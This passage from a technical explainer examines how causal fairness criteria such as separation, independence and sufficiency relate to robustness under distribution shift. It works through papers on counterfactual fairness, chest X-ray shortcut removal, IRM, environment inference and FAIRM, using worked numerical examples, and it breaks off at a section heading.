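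To see why, take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires their average chance across all their possible counterfactual scores to equal that maximum. This can happen only if every chance in the average equals the maximum, so everybody of the other race must have the same chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone else must have it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

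This result does not apply to the university example because changing any applicant's group shifts their test score by exactly 10 points. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. They also simulated 100,000 applicants and found policies that produced both more graduates and a more diverse student body than the counterfactually fair one. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake might still accept fewer graduates and less diversity, but a lottery is hard to defend as a way to help disadvantaged applicants.

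### Who decides which paths are fair?

A causal graph can show that sex affects admission through department choice, but not whether that effect is fair. Kusner and colleagues, like Chiappa and Gillam, are willing to accept the effect at Berkeley because applicants chose their departments. Someone who thinks upbringing or hostile departments shaped those choices could use the same graph but block the path through department choice as unfair.

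The usual reply, made in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), is that a graph at least makes the assumptions explicit. The primer goes further, arguing that every method for measuring or reducing bias relies on causal and ethical assumptions, even if it never mentions causes, which it calls the "no fair lunch" problem. Independence, for example, rules out differences between groups even when people consider them legitimate.

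This is a good reason to draw the graph, but the graph does not resolve the disagreement. In the university example, two committee members could agree on every equation and still admit different applicants. One might see advanced courses as evidence of preparation, while the other might point out that many schools do not offer them.

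## When do fairness and robustness become the same requirement?

Counterfactual fairness builds a causal model into the definition of fairness, so people who disagree about the model also disagree about what is fair. Makar and D'Amour instead keep separation and independence as the fairness criteria and use the causal graph only to work out which of the two also protects a predictive model when the environment changes. They conclude that separation does this for chest X-rays.

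### The setting

In Makar and D'Amour's graph, pneumonia (Y) and sex (A) both affect the image (X), and they are correlated although neither affects the other. The theory adds three assumptions:

- The disease affects the image only through a part of it, X*, which sex does not affect.
- Some function of the image recovers X* exactly, although nobody needs to know what the function is.
- The training data contain every combination of sex and disease that can occur later.

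Environments differ only in P(A | Y), the proportions of women among the ill and among the healthy. The overall rate of pneumonia and the way disease and sex appear on an X-ray stay the same. Makar and D'Amour find this plausible for X-rays because pneumonia looks much the same in men and women.

### Why separation makes the risk invariant

Write R_ay for a model's expected loss on patients of sex a with label y. Images of ill women, for example, have the same distribution in every environment, so R_ay never changes. The model's overall risk in environment e is

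Rᵉ = Σ_y P(y)·[Pᵉ(A = 0 | y)·R₀y + Pᵉ(A = 1 | y)·R₁y].

Only the weights Pᵉ(A | y) vary. Under separation, women and men with the same label have the same distribution of scores, so R₀y = R₁y. Since the two weights add up to 1, they drop out of the formula, and the risk is the same in every environment.

The argument partly works in reverse. If the risk is the same whatever the weights, then R₀y must equal R₁y for each label. For yes-or-no decisions with a loss that counts errors, this means equal error rates, which is separation, so the two requirements are identical in that case.

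Fairness and robustness are not the same requirement for scores, because two groups can have equal average loss but different detection rates. Suppose every ill man scores 0.6, while half of the ill women score 0.9 and the other half 0.4. Average logarithmic loss is then the same for ill men and ill women, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6². But a threshold of 0.5 would identify all the ill men and only half of the ill women.

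### The best risk-invariant predictor

Among all risk-invariant predictors, the most accurate is E[Y | X*], the probability of pneumonia given the part of the image that carries the disease. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, proved this in three steps:

1. Imagine an environment where sex and disease are unrelated. Once we know X*, the rest of the image tells us nothing more about the disease, so no predictor can beat E[Y | X*] there.
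2. E[Y | X*] depends only on X*, which has the same distribution given the label in every environment. Its risk is therefore the same everywhere.
3. Any other risk-invariant predictor also has a constant risk. It cannot beat E[Y | X*] in the imagined environment, so it cannot beat it anywhere.

This predictor satisfies separation, because X* does not depend on sex among patients with the same label. If pneumonia is more common in one sex and X* is informative, the predictor violates independence, because that sex has a higher average score.

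An example shows the size of these effects. Of 1,000 patients, 30% have pneumonia. Women make up 90% of the ill and men 90% of the healthy, which we call an alignment of 90%. This gives 270 ill women, 30 ill men, 70 healthy women and 630 healthy men. Let X* be a single mark that appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers as the alignment changes.

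| Classifier | 90% (training) | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all women | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Flags women with the mark | 90.2% | 75% | 59.8% |
| Flags everyone with the mark | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flags men with the mark and a third of women with it | 66.6% | 76.7% | 86.8% |

The third classifier is right 80% of the time in every combination of sex and disease, so it satisfies separation and its accuracy never changes. In the training data it flags 68% of women and 23% of men, which violates independence. The fourth classifier satisfies independence in training by dropping about two-thirds of the women's flags at random. It catches 27% of ill women and 80% of ill men, and its accuracy again depends on the alignment, but in the opposite direction.

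In training, the second classifier is at least as accurate as any other that sees only sex and the mark, yet it misses every ill man. Requiring separation lowers accuracy by ten points in the training hospital, and the separated classifier is the more accurate of the two only when the alignment falls below about 63%. Separation therefore conflicts with maximising accuracy on the training distribution, but not with seeking the best accuracy that does not depend on the alignment.

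Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derived a formula for how far the correlation shifts an ordinary model's predictions. In the same causal setting, the best prediction on the training data has log-odds equal to those of E[Y | X*] plus

λ(a) = log[P(A = a | Y = 1) / P(A = a | Y = 0)].

At 90% alignment, λ is log 9 for women and −log 9 for men. If X* implies a 50% chance of pneumonia, a woman would therefore get a score of 90% and a man 10%.

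### The chest X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on CheXpert. They kept 21,232 X-ray studies in which the patient either clearly had pneumonia or had no abnormality, and set aside 30% for testing. They left out many of the healthy women so that the training data had the same proportions as the example above. They then made six test sets with alignments of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%, and kept the rate of pneumonia fixed.

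They trained the same type of network in four ways. Three of these penalise the difference between the network's representations of women and men, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if two distributions are identical.

- Ordinary training uses no such penalty.
- The independence penalty compares all women with all men.
- The direct separation penalty compares ill women with ill men, and healthy women with healthy men.
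- The weighted penalty comes from research on robustness. It reweights the patients so that sex and disease are unrelated, then compares all women with all men.

The weight for a patient with label y and sex a is P(y)P(a)/P(y, a). With these proportions, each ill man has a weight of 6.6 and each ill woman 0.38. Independence is a sensible target in the reweighted data because E[Y | X*] satisfies it there.

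The ordinary network had the highest AUROC at the training alignment, but its performance fell quickly as the alignment changed. The network with the independence penalty relied on sex in reverse, like the fourth classifier in the table. The direct separation penalty weakened the dependence on sex without removing it. The weighted penalty gave a lower AUROC at the training alignment than ordinary training or the direct penalty, but a higher one on the test sets that differed most from the training data.

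Makar and D'Amour measured violations of separation by the largest difference in average score between women and men with the same label. They measured robustness by the gap between the highest and lowest loss across the six test sets. Methods that came closer to separation were also more robust. This did not hold for independence. The independence penalty brought the average scores of women and men closer together than the weighted penalty did, but it produced a less robust network.

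Surprisingly, the weighted penalty achieved separation better than the direct penalty, which was designed to achieve it. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to the small batches in which the network processes its training data. A batch of 64 images contains about 19 ill patients, only two of them men, so the direct penalty compares about 17 ill women with two ill men. The weighted penalty compares about 22 women with 42 men. Consistent with this explanation, the direct penalty's value on the training data poorly predicted its value on new data. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking for such a discrepancy on validation data before choosing between the two penalties. A weakness of the weighted penalty is that a handful of patients would carry most of the weight if base rates were even more skewed. Larger batches could well change the ranking of the two methods.

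Makar and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment on CheXpert, with these average AUROCs over five runs:

| Method | Same distribution as training | Pneumonia equally common in both sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Independence penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Direct separation penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting without a penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

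A model that satisfied separation exactly would score the same in both columns. The weighted penalty's AUROC fell by 0.10, so that network still relied on sex to some extent. The direct penalty's AUROC fell by only 0.02, so the weighted penalty's advantage in this experiment was accuracy, not invariance. The result for ordinary training also looks too low, because sex alone would give an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the first column. The ordinary network therefore didn't fully exploit even the shortcut, and its results varied a lot between runs.

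Unlike IRM, the weighted penalty needs only one training environment, and the user can choose its settings without any data from the shifted distribution. Makar and colleagues discard every setting for which the penalty on validation data is significantly above zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. However, someone has to identify the shortcut in advance and label it for every training example. For example, a penalty on sex does not stop a network from using the hospital's scanner as a shortcut.

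### Editing the shortcut out of text

With text, one can change the shortcut itself. Matton and colleagues use a second model to rewrite a biography once as a man's and once as a woman's, then average the original model's predictions for the two versions. By the formula above, each version shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. The average therefore ranks people in the same order as the best invariant predictor, although the probabilities may be wrong.

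They fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals, the pair on which IRM had done worst in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments. Gender predicted the occupation 95% of the time in training, and this association was reversed in the test data. Averaging over the two versions raised the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. In a second task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was an added sentence giving someone's opinion of the solution. Averaging raised the AUROC on this task from 0.06 to 0.70.

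The gain for occupations was much smaller, from 0.76 to 0.79, in models without this skewed fine-tuning. The method also depends on accurate edits. Replacing names and pronouns is fairly easy, but nobody has an equally simple way to change the apparent sex of a chest X-ray.

### The right criterion depends on the causal direction

Separation is not always the criterion that goes with robustness. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a stricter condition, counterfactual invariance, which extends counterfactual fairness to attributes of any kind, such as a film's genre. The paper shows that the condition's implications for observed data depend on which variables cause which, and on why the attribute and the label are correlated.

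| Causal structure | Example | Implied criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The label produces the text | Predicting a film's star rating from a review, where genre should not matter | Separation |
| The text produces the label, and the attribute and label share a hidden cause | Predicting whether readers find a review helpful, where sentiment should not matter; book reviews are more positive and book buyers vote "helpful" more often | Independence |
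| The text produces the label, and selection links the attribute and label | The same task, if the dataset keeps mainly reviews that are positive or helpful | Separation |

In the helpfulness example, the type of product affects both the sentiment and the votes, but not the parts of the text that sentiment does not change, such as the topic. Those parts are therefore independent of sentiment, and so is any prediction based on them. Selection breaks this independence. If a review can enter the dataset by being either positive or helpful, the negative reviews will be unusually helpful, so sentiment becomes correlated with whatever makes a review helpful. The correlation disappears among reviews with the same label, so separation is the right criterion. This third case also requires the link between attribute and label to be purely spurious.

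Anthis and Veitch simulated three kinds of bias, including the one that leads to sufficiency. For each kind, the counterfactually fair model's gap between groups was at most 0.004 on the matching criterion, but between 0.08 and 0.82 on the other two.

A model can satisfy the matching criterion without being counterfactually invariant, as in the example of the university that admits women by lottery. Veitch and colleagues therefore used BERT, a pretrained language model, to test whether penalising violations of the criterion helps in practice.

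One experiment used Amazon reviews in which common words such as "the" had been altered to carry a spurious signal. The task was to predict the reviewer's score, so the label causes the text. When the signal was switched in the test reviews, a model trained with a separation penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the best result with an independence penalty.

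Next they made sentiment the attribute. The two tasks were to predict whether a review was helpful and whether the product belonged to the "Clothing" category, which influences what reviewers write. To imitate a change of sentiment, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the models less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the independence penalty made the clothing model more sensitive.

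The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance under the largest shift. The researchers created the correlations themselves, partly by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. The results therefore confirm that the penalties work when the causal structure is known, but not that developers can identify that structure in naturally occurring data.

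A third dataset, MNLI, contains an unintended correlation. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and sentences with words like "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The separation penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group with little loss of overall accuracy, while the independence penalty gave no improvement. When the separation penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer every time.

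### Invariance across environments

The data often record which environment each example came from but not the spurious attribute. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask which kind of invariance across environments is appropriate in that case. They assume that a hidden factor affects the input but not the label, and that its correlation with the label varies between environments. Three kinds of causal structure fit these assumptions, and each has its own condition on the representation Φ, where E denotes the environment.

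| Causal structure | Condition | Does invariance give robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| The label produces the stable features | Φ ⊥ E given Y | Yes, if the base rate changes little |
| The stable features produce the label, which shares a hidden cause with the spurious factor | Φ ⊥ E | Not without further assumptions |
| The stable features are the label's causal parents, and other features are its effects | Y ⊥ E given Φ | Yes |

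The conditions resemble the fairness criteria of separation, independence and sufficiency, with the environment in place of the protected attribute. But an environment and a protected attribute play different causal roles, and Veitch and colleagues warn against treating them as interchangeable.

IRM aims at the third condition. Wang and Veitch apply IRM to the first structure, using a two-bit version of Colored MNIST in which the label produces both shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% to 95% of the time in training and 10% at test time. The share of positive labels varies from 10% to 90% between training environments. The probability of a positive label given a positive shape is therefore 25% in one environment and 96% in another, so even shape, the stable feature, fails IRM's invariance requirement.

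IRMv1 learned a model that predicts a positive label only when both bits are positive, which gives it 42.5% accuracy in the test environment. Reweighting the examples so that every environment had the same label proportions raised the accuracy to 75%, the best possible.

Wang and Veitch then made shape the cause of the label and kept the other relationships the same. Plain IRMv1 found the right predictor, while the reweighted version learned to output zero for everything. Researchers who use IRM often balance the labels as a routine step without reporting it, and according to Wang and Veitch, this balancing amounts to changing the causal assumption. They also note that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, yet the comparisons often leave out methods that enforce the first condition. This may explain part of IRM's poor record.

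### What breaks the result

The equivalence between separation and robustness weakens when the attribute changes how the label appears in the input. Makar and D'Amour give the example of diagnosing heart conditions from an electrocardiogram, where the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult. Separation still implies risk invariance, because the proof doesn't use X*, but the best risk-invariant predictor may no longer be worth using.

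Veitch and colleagues prove this with an extreme case, adapted here to the X-rays. Suppose the only sign of the disease is a mark that appears in ill women and nobody else. A classifier that satisfies separation has to ignore the mark, and if it calls everyone healthy, it is right 70% of the time. A classifier that flags the mark is right 97% of the time at 90% alignment and 73% at 10%. Its accuracy varies but never falls below 70%. Here risk invariance and good worst-case performance are different goals, and separation achieves only the first.

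A more basic problem arises when a combination of label and attribute is missing from the training data. In the extreme version of the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, sex predicted pneumonia perfectly, so one sex had no ill patients in the training data. The weight P(y)P(a)/P(y, a) for that combination then requires division by zero, and no penalty can supply the missing information about how pneumonia looks in that sex. A very rare combination is nearly as bad, because a few patients have to represent the whole group.

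The guarantee also covers only one kind of shift. If the overall rate of disease changes, a model's error rates for the ill and the healthy stay the same, but its accuracy changes. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy is right 76% of the time when 30% of patients are ill, and 72% of the time when 10% are. If a new scanner changes the images themselves, the losses R_ay can change too, and the proof does not rule out a larger change for one sex than for the other.

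Finally, the attribute may affect the label, as age does with pneumonia. A model that must ignore age gives up information that would help in most hospitals. Its risk still stays constant when the ages of ill and healthy patients change, provided the other assumptions hold. But that shift may never happen, so the developers need some other reason to impose separation.

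## What happens when protected groups are used as training environments?

The paper that introduced IRM ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom suggests treating groups of people as environments. Arjovsky and colleagues did not develop the idea or say which kind of fairness it would produce, but this can be derived from the definition of an invariant predictor.

### From invariance to sufficiency

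If the environments are the values of a protected attribute A and the label is yes or no, IRM requires a representation Φ for which

P(Y = 1 | Φ(X) = h, A = a) is the same for every group a.

In other words, Y ⊥ A | Φ(X), which is sufficiency applied to the representation. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) made this link explicit. If the model's score R equals the shared probability of a positive label given Φ(X), the score satisfies sufficiency too. Everyone who scores r then has a probability of r, so the average among them is also r in every group.

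Sufficiency puts no limit on differences in error rates or selection rates. Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants have a good credit history and approves those who are more likely than not to repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a good history | 75% | 25% |
| Repayment rate with a good history | 80% | 80% |
| Repayment rate with a poor history | 40% | 40% |
| Applicants approved | 75% | 25% |
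| Approved among those who would repay | 86% | 40% |
| Approved among those who would default | 50% | 10% |

Credit history passes IRM's test because borrowers with the same history repay at the same rate in both groups. Yet a reliable borrower in group 2 is less than half as likely to get a loan as one in group 1.

The constraint can also discard information that is useful for a minority. Suppose half of each group belongs to a savings club, and membership is all the lender knows about an applicant. In group 1, 60% of both members and non-members repay. In group 2, 90% of members repay but only 30% of non-members. Because membership implies different repayment rates in the two groups, IRM has to ignore it and give everyone a score of 60%. Approving everyone is then the right decision for 60% of group 2. A model that also sees the group can use membership for group 2 alone and make the right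 decision for 80% of that group, and its scores also satisfy sufficiency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this kind of collapse to invariant but uninformative features among the ways invariant training can fail.

IRM may not be needed to achieve sufficiency. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score whose risk is close to the lowest possible must also be close to satisfying sufficiency, so ordinary training (ERM) tends to produce it without a penalty. A score can also satisfy sufficiency but predict badly, for example by giving every member of a group that group's average outcome. The IRM penalty is therefore most useful when the inputs do not reveal the group, or when a relationship shared by the known groups is more likely to hold for new ones.

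Other methods use "invariance" to mean that the representation has the same distribution in every group, either overall or among people with the same label. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that both versions conflict with sufficiency when prevalence differs between groups. The overall version conflicts because if two groups had the same mix of features, and each feature value implied the same probability of disease, the disease would be equally common in both.

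### Toxic comments

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested whether IRM makes a classifier that detects toxic comments fairer. In Civil Comments, a dataset of comments on news articles, annotators rated about 28% of the comments about black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of comments overall. A classifier may therefore learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

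The researchers ran separate experiments for four identities. They built environments that differed in how strongly identity was linked to toxicity, rather than using the groups themselves as environments. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the identity. Toxicity matched the mention of the identity in 80% of comments in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. A pretrained language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, which a logistic regression, trained with either ERM or IRM, used to classify the comment.

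The table gives results in the test environment, with ERM first and IRM second. The separation gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between comments about the identity and other comments. The independence gap is the difference in the share of comments flagged as toxic.

| Identity | Accuracy (%) | Separation gap (points) | Independence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
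| Black | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 | 10.3 → 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 | 9.8 → 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 5.4 |

IRM was more accurate for three of the four identities and had a smaller separation gap for all four, though most of the gaps remained large. It lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy on data like the training data. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model unaffected by the spurious correlation would reach about 80% in the test environment, so IRM achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

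The small independence gaps don't show that IRM ignored identity. In the test environment, 10% of the comments about the identity are toxic, compared with 90% of the others. A classifier with 80% accuracy and identical error rates for both groups of comments would flag 26% of the comments about the identity and 74% of the others, a gap of 48 points. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers told the models directly whether each comment was about the identity. ERM's test accuracy fell by about 12 points on average, and IRM's by about 3.

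The design also explains why IRM improved separation here, although using groups as environments leads to sufficiency. Toxic comments make up half of every environment, so a feature that reflects only toxicity implies the same probability of toxicity in each and passes IRM's test. If the environments had been comments about the identity and all other comments, about 85% of the first and 15% of the second would have been toxic in training, and the same feature would have failed the test. The fairness criterion that IRM promotes therefore depends on how the researcher divides the data.

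IRM probably relied on the length of the comment. Adragna and colleagues replaced the original representation with one built from individual word vectors. IRM's average test accuracy was 62.3% when they summed the vectors, which preserves information about length, but no better than guessing when they averaged them, which removes it. Comment length does not cause toxicity, and it would predict toxicity poorly on a platform that limits the length of posts.

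This workshop paper used artificially balanced data and a simple model, and the researchers used the test environment to help choose the training settings. Their results show that IRM can reduce reliance on a group when the group's link with the label varies in the training data, but they do not show that forums or countries would provide suitable variation.

### Inferring the environments

Developers often lack data on protected attributes, because collecting them may be illegal or intrusive. Creager and colleagues therefore proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which constructs environments from a model's own weaknesses:

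1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that the IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or another method that requires them.

If the reference model for Colored MNIST relies only on colour, the partition that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second. In the original environments, the probability of the label given the colour differed by only 0.1. The stronger contrast in the new partition may explain why EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments.

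The idea resembles earlier work on fairness without demographics, which looks for the groups a model serves worst and improves its performance on them. Creager and colleagues compared EIIL with one such method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), on a version of the Adult income data. In the training data, 94% of men and 6% of women had a high income, and the test data reversed these figures. ERM was 31.1% accurate on the test data, ARL 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%. EIIL's scores were also better calibrated over the whole test set. Creager and colleagues take this as a sign of sufficiency, but overall calibration does not guarantee calibration within each group.

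On two other datasets, they used the inferred environments to train with group DRO instead of IRM. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on Civil Comments. With the true groups, group DRO reached 84.6% and 69.8%. These gains are evidence that the inferred environments are useful, but they provide little evidence about IRM.

EIIL still used some information about groups. On Civil Comments, the researchers chose its settings by accuracy in the worst group, which requires group labels for the validation data. On the Adult data, they chose the settings using the test set, which they acknowledge makes the results too optimistic.

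A more basic weakness is that EIIL treats whatever the reference model has learned as spurious. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST below 10%, shape became a better predictor than colour. ERM learned shape, and EIIL then trained a model to avoid shape, which failed on the test data.

### Why the data alone cannot identify the groups

No method can avoid this problem using only the inputs and labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with two binary features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives two ways the same data could have arisen.

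| | X₁ matches the label | X₂ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| Account 1, second environment | 75% | 90% |
| Account 2, first environment | 80% | 85% |
| Account 2, second environment | 70% | 85% |
| Both accounts, pooled | 75% | 85% |

X₁ is the stable feature in the first account and X₂ in the second. The features' errors are independent, so pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same distribution in both accounts. A lender with two unrecorded groups of applicants could not tell which feature is stable across both groups. Lin, Tan and colleagues also proved a general version of this result.

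Colored MNIST matches the first account. The researchers also built a version that matches the second, in which the label follows colour while its link with shape varies. On this version, EIIL's test accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ERM and 84.7% for IRM with the true environments. EIIL's success on the original task therefore depended on ERM preferring the spurious feature.

We need additional information, such as the time or place at which each example was collected, to identify the stable features. The ZIN method uses this information to divide the data, subject to two conditions. Once we know the stable features, the extra information must not further help us predict the label. It must also let us divide the data so that the link between each spurious feature and the label differs across groups. The first condition rules out dividing people by the outcome itself, since even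 a stable feature would then fail the test for stability.

One test of ZIN used CelebA photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender, and the task was to recognise smiles. ZIN did not receive gender labels but could use other annotations, such as whether the person was young or had blond hair. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 50.5% for EIIL and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. Useful annotations can therefore replace some of the missing gender information, but choosing them requires knowledge of the data.

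### Requiring invariance only among similar groups

A single invariant predictor may be of little use when the groups are known but very different. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, propose grouping similar environments into clusters and applying IRM within each cluster.

They illustrate this with the equation

Y = X₁ + P·X₂ + noise,

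where P differs between clusters. IRM across all of them has to discard X₂, even though it is a cause of Y. If the three terms X₁, X₂ and noise have equal variance and P is 2 in one cluster, this makes the squared error there five times as large. Applying IRM within each cluster keeps X₂ and can still remove features whose relationship with Y varies inside the cluster.

Their experiment used 24 simulated environments with one feature and two classes. The class means were 1 and 2 in the first environment, and both rose by a fixed step from each environment to the next. The classifier was a threshold on the feature. The researchers divided the environments into between 1 and 24 clusters of equal size and trained one threshold for each cluster. Using one cluster is equivalent to ordinary IRM, while using 24 is equivalent to training a separate ERM model for each environment.

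With a small step of 0.1, IRM with a single cluster kept error rates similar across environments. Using more clusters reduced errors overall but increased the differences between environments, though by relatively little when the classes overlapped a great deal. With a step of 1, clustering usually made less difference, but it appeared to improve both measures when the classes were well separated. This exception arises because, if the classes are equally common, a single threshold can separate them in only one of the 24 environments and is wrong half the time in the others, while a separate threshold for each environment is almost always right.

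Choraria and colleagues measured fairness by the variance of the error rates. They describe this as roughly equivalent to sufficiency, but the two are quite different. A classifier that puts everyone in the same class is wrong 50% of the time in every environment here, so it counts as perfectly fair by their measure. In the credit example, scores that satisfy sufficiency lead to wrong decisions for 25% of group 1 and 35% of group 2.

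They concede that it is unclear how to apply the method to real data, because the user has to choose the clusters and work out which one each new person belongs to. If the clusters are protected groups, the method also applies different rules to different groups and places no fairness constraint between them.

### FAIRM's stronger guarantee

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, take the opposite approach and strengthen the invariance requirement. Their method accepts a representation Φ only if, for every function u that the final layer of the model could compute, two averages are the same in all training environments:

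E[u(Φ(X))·Y] and E[u(Φ(X))²].

Among the representations that pass, it picks the most accurate. The reason for these two conditions is clear from the squared error,

E[(Y − u(Φ(X)))²] = E[Y²] − 2E[u(Φ(X))·Y] + E[u(Φ(X))²].

The last two terms are constant across environments, so any difference in error between environments comes from E[Y²], which no model can influence.

FAIRM is guaranteed to have the lowest possible worst-case error over a broad family of environments under two main conditions. Some representation must satisfy the requirements in all environments, including future ones, and the training environments must be diverse enough to expose every representation that does not. If the final layer can also represent the true average label given the features, the scores are calibrated in every environment, which Li and Zhang call multi-calibration. When the environments are protected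 groups, this implies sufficiency. With finite data, the method allows small differences in the two averages, and the extra error is at most a small multiple of these tolerances.

These requirements exclude many cases where fairness is difficult. If the final layer can output a constant, the first average includes E[Y], so no representation passes unless every group has the same base rate. Separation and sufficiency conflict only when base rates differ, so in that case FAIRM's guarantee covers only groups without this conflict. Even without a constant, the method would reject credit history in the earlier example, because a good history is three times as common in group 1. Li and Zhang tested FAIRM on simulated data and MNIST digits, where researchers can ensure the conditions hold.

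### Are fairness and robustness methods interchangeable?

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, claims much more broadly that if two problems have the same amount of bias, methods developed for one should work on the other. Mehta defines bias as the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y), which measures how much the prediction Ŷ reveals about the attribute A once we know the true label Y. This quantity is zero exactly when separation holds. Mehta's main theorem is that if two problems have similar bias and their inputs overlap enough, accuracy in the worst group will also be similar.

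This cannot be right as stated, because bias as Mehta defines it does not measure how hard a task is. Suppose a single feature matches the label 90% of the time in one task and 70% in another, regardless of group. A model that follows the feature has zero bias in both tasks, and the inputs overlap by 0.8, far above the paper's usual threshold of 0.2. Yet accuracy in the worst group is 90% in the first task and 70% in the second.

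The experiments do not resolve the problems with the argument. Mehta lists CelebA and the Adult income data as an equivalent pair whose worst-group accuracies differ by 3.7 points, but the paper's results for ordinary training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points. Mehta also reports that methods trained on CelebA did almost as well on the Adult data as methods trained there from scratch, and that the transfer required only running the trained model. A network trained on photographs cannot take census records as input, so it is unclear what the experiment transferred.

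A more limited equivalence has better support. Creager and colleagues match fairness methods that equalise a quantity across groups with robustness methods that equalise the same quantity across environments.

| Quantity equalised | Robustness method | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | REx | Equal loss in every group |
| Outcome probability given the features | IRM | Sufficiency |
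| Predictions given the true label | Conditional adversarial training | Separation |

Methods in the same row can share algorithms. In the chest X-ray experiment, for instance, a penalty from robustness research achieved separation better than one designed for that purpose. The same model can also be acceptable under one row and unacceptable under another, as with the lender's use of credit history, which satisfies the second requirement but violates the other two.

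## Does a model that is fair in one population stay fair in another?

A hospital can only check a model's fairness on patients it has data for. A fairness criterion that holds for them may fail at another hospital using the same model, because error rates depend on the patients as well as the model.

### The same test on different patients

Suppose that, in each of two groups, a test detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In hospital A, 75% of the ill patients in each group have severe disease. In hospital B the same is true of group 1, but patients in group 2 come in earlier, and only 25% of their cases are severe.

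| | Severe cases among the ill | Ill patients detected | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, both groups | 75% | 80% | 10% |
| Hospital B, group 1 | 75% | 80% | 10% |
| Hospital B, group 2 | 25% | 60% | 10% |

The test satisfies separation in hospital A, but in hospital B it misses 40% of the ill patients in group 2 and 20% of those in group 1. Separation keeps a model's risk constant when only the proportions of the groups among the ill and the healthy change, but here the ill patients themselves differ between the hospitals.

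A medical test's accuracy can change from one population to another, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease that people have when a measurement, such as blood glucose, exceeds a threshold. The test measures this value with error, so the people it misclassifies are mostly close to the threshold. In two populations where 20% of people had the disease, the test detected 85% of cases in one and 98% in the other, where fewer people were close to the threshold.

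A change in prevalence alone harms fairness less. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that separation carries over exactly if prevalence changes within groups but the inputs keep the same distribution among people with the same label and group. Independence usually does not carry over. If 20% of each group in hospital A is ill, the test flags 24% of each. If prevalence in group 2 then rises to 40%, the test flags 38% of that group. A positive result is also correct more often in group 2 (84% of the time) than in group 1 (67%).

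But prevalence and severity often change together. If average blood glucose falls in a population, fewer people have the disease and a larger share of those who do are close to the threshold, so the test detects a smaller share of them. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review in which about a third of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests showed a significant link between prevalence and error rates.

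### How often does fairness transfer?

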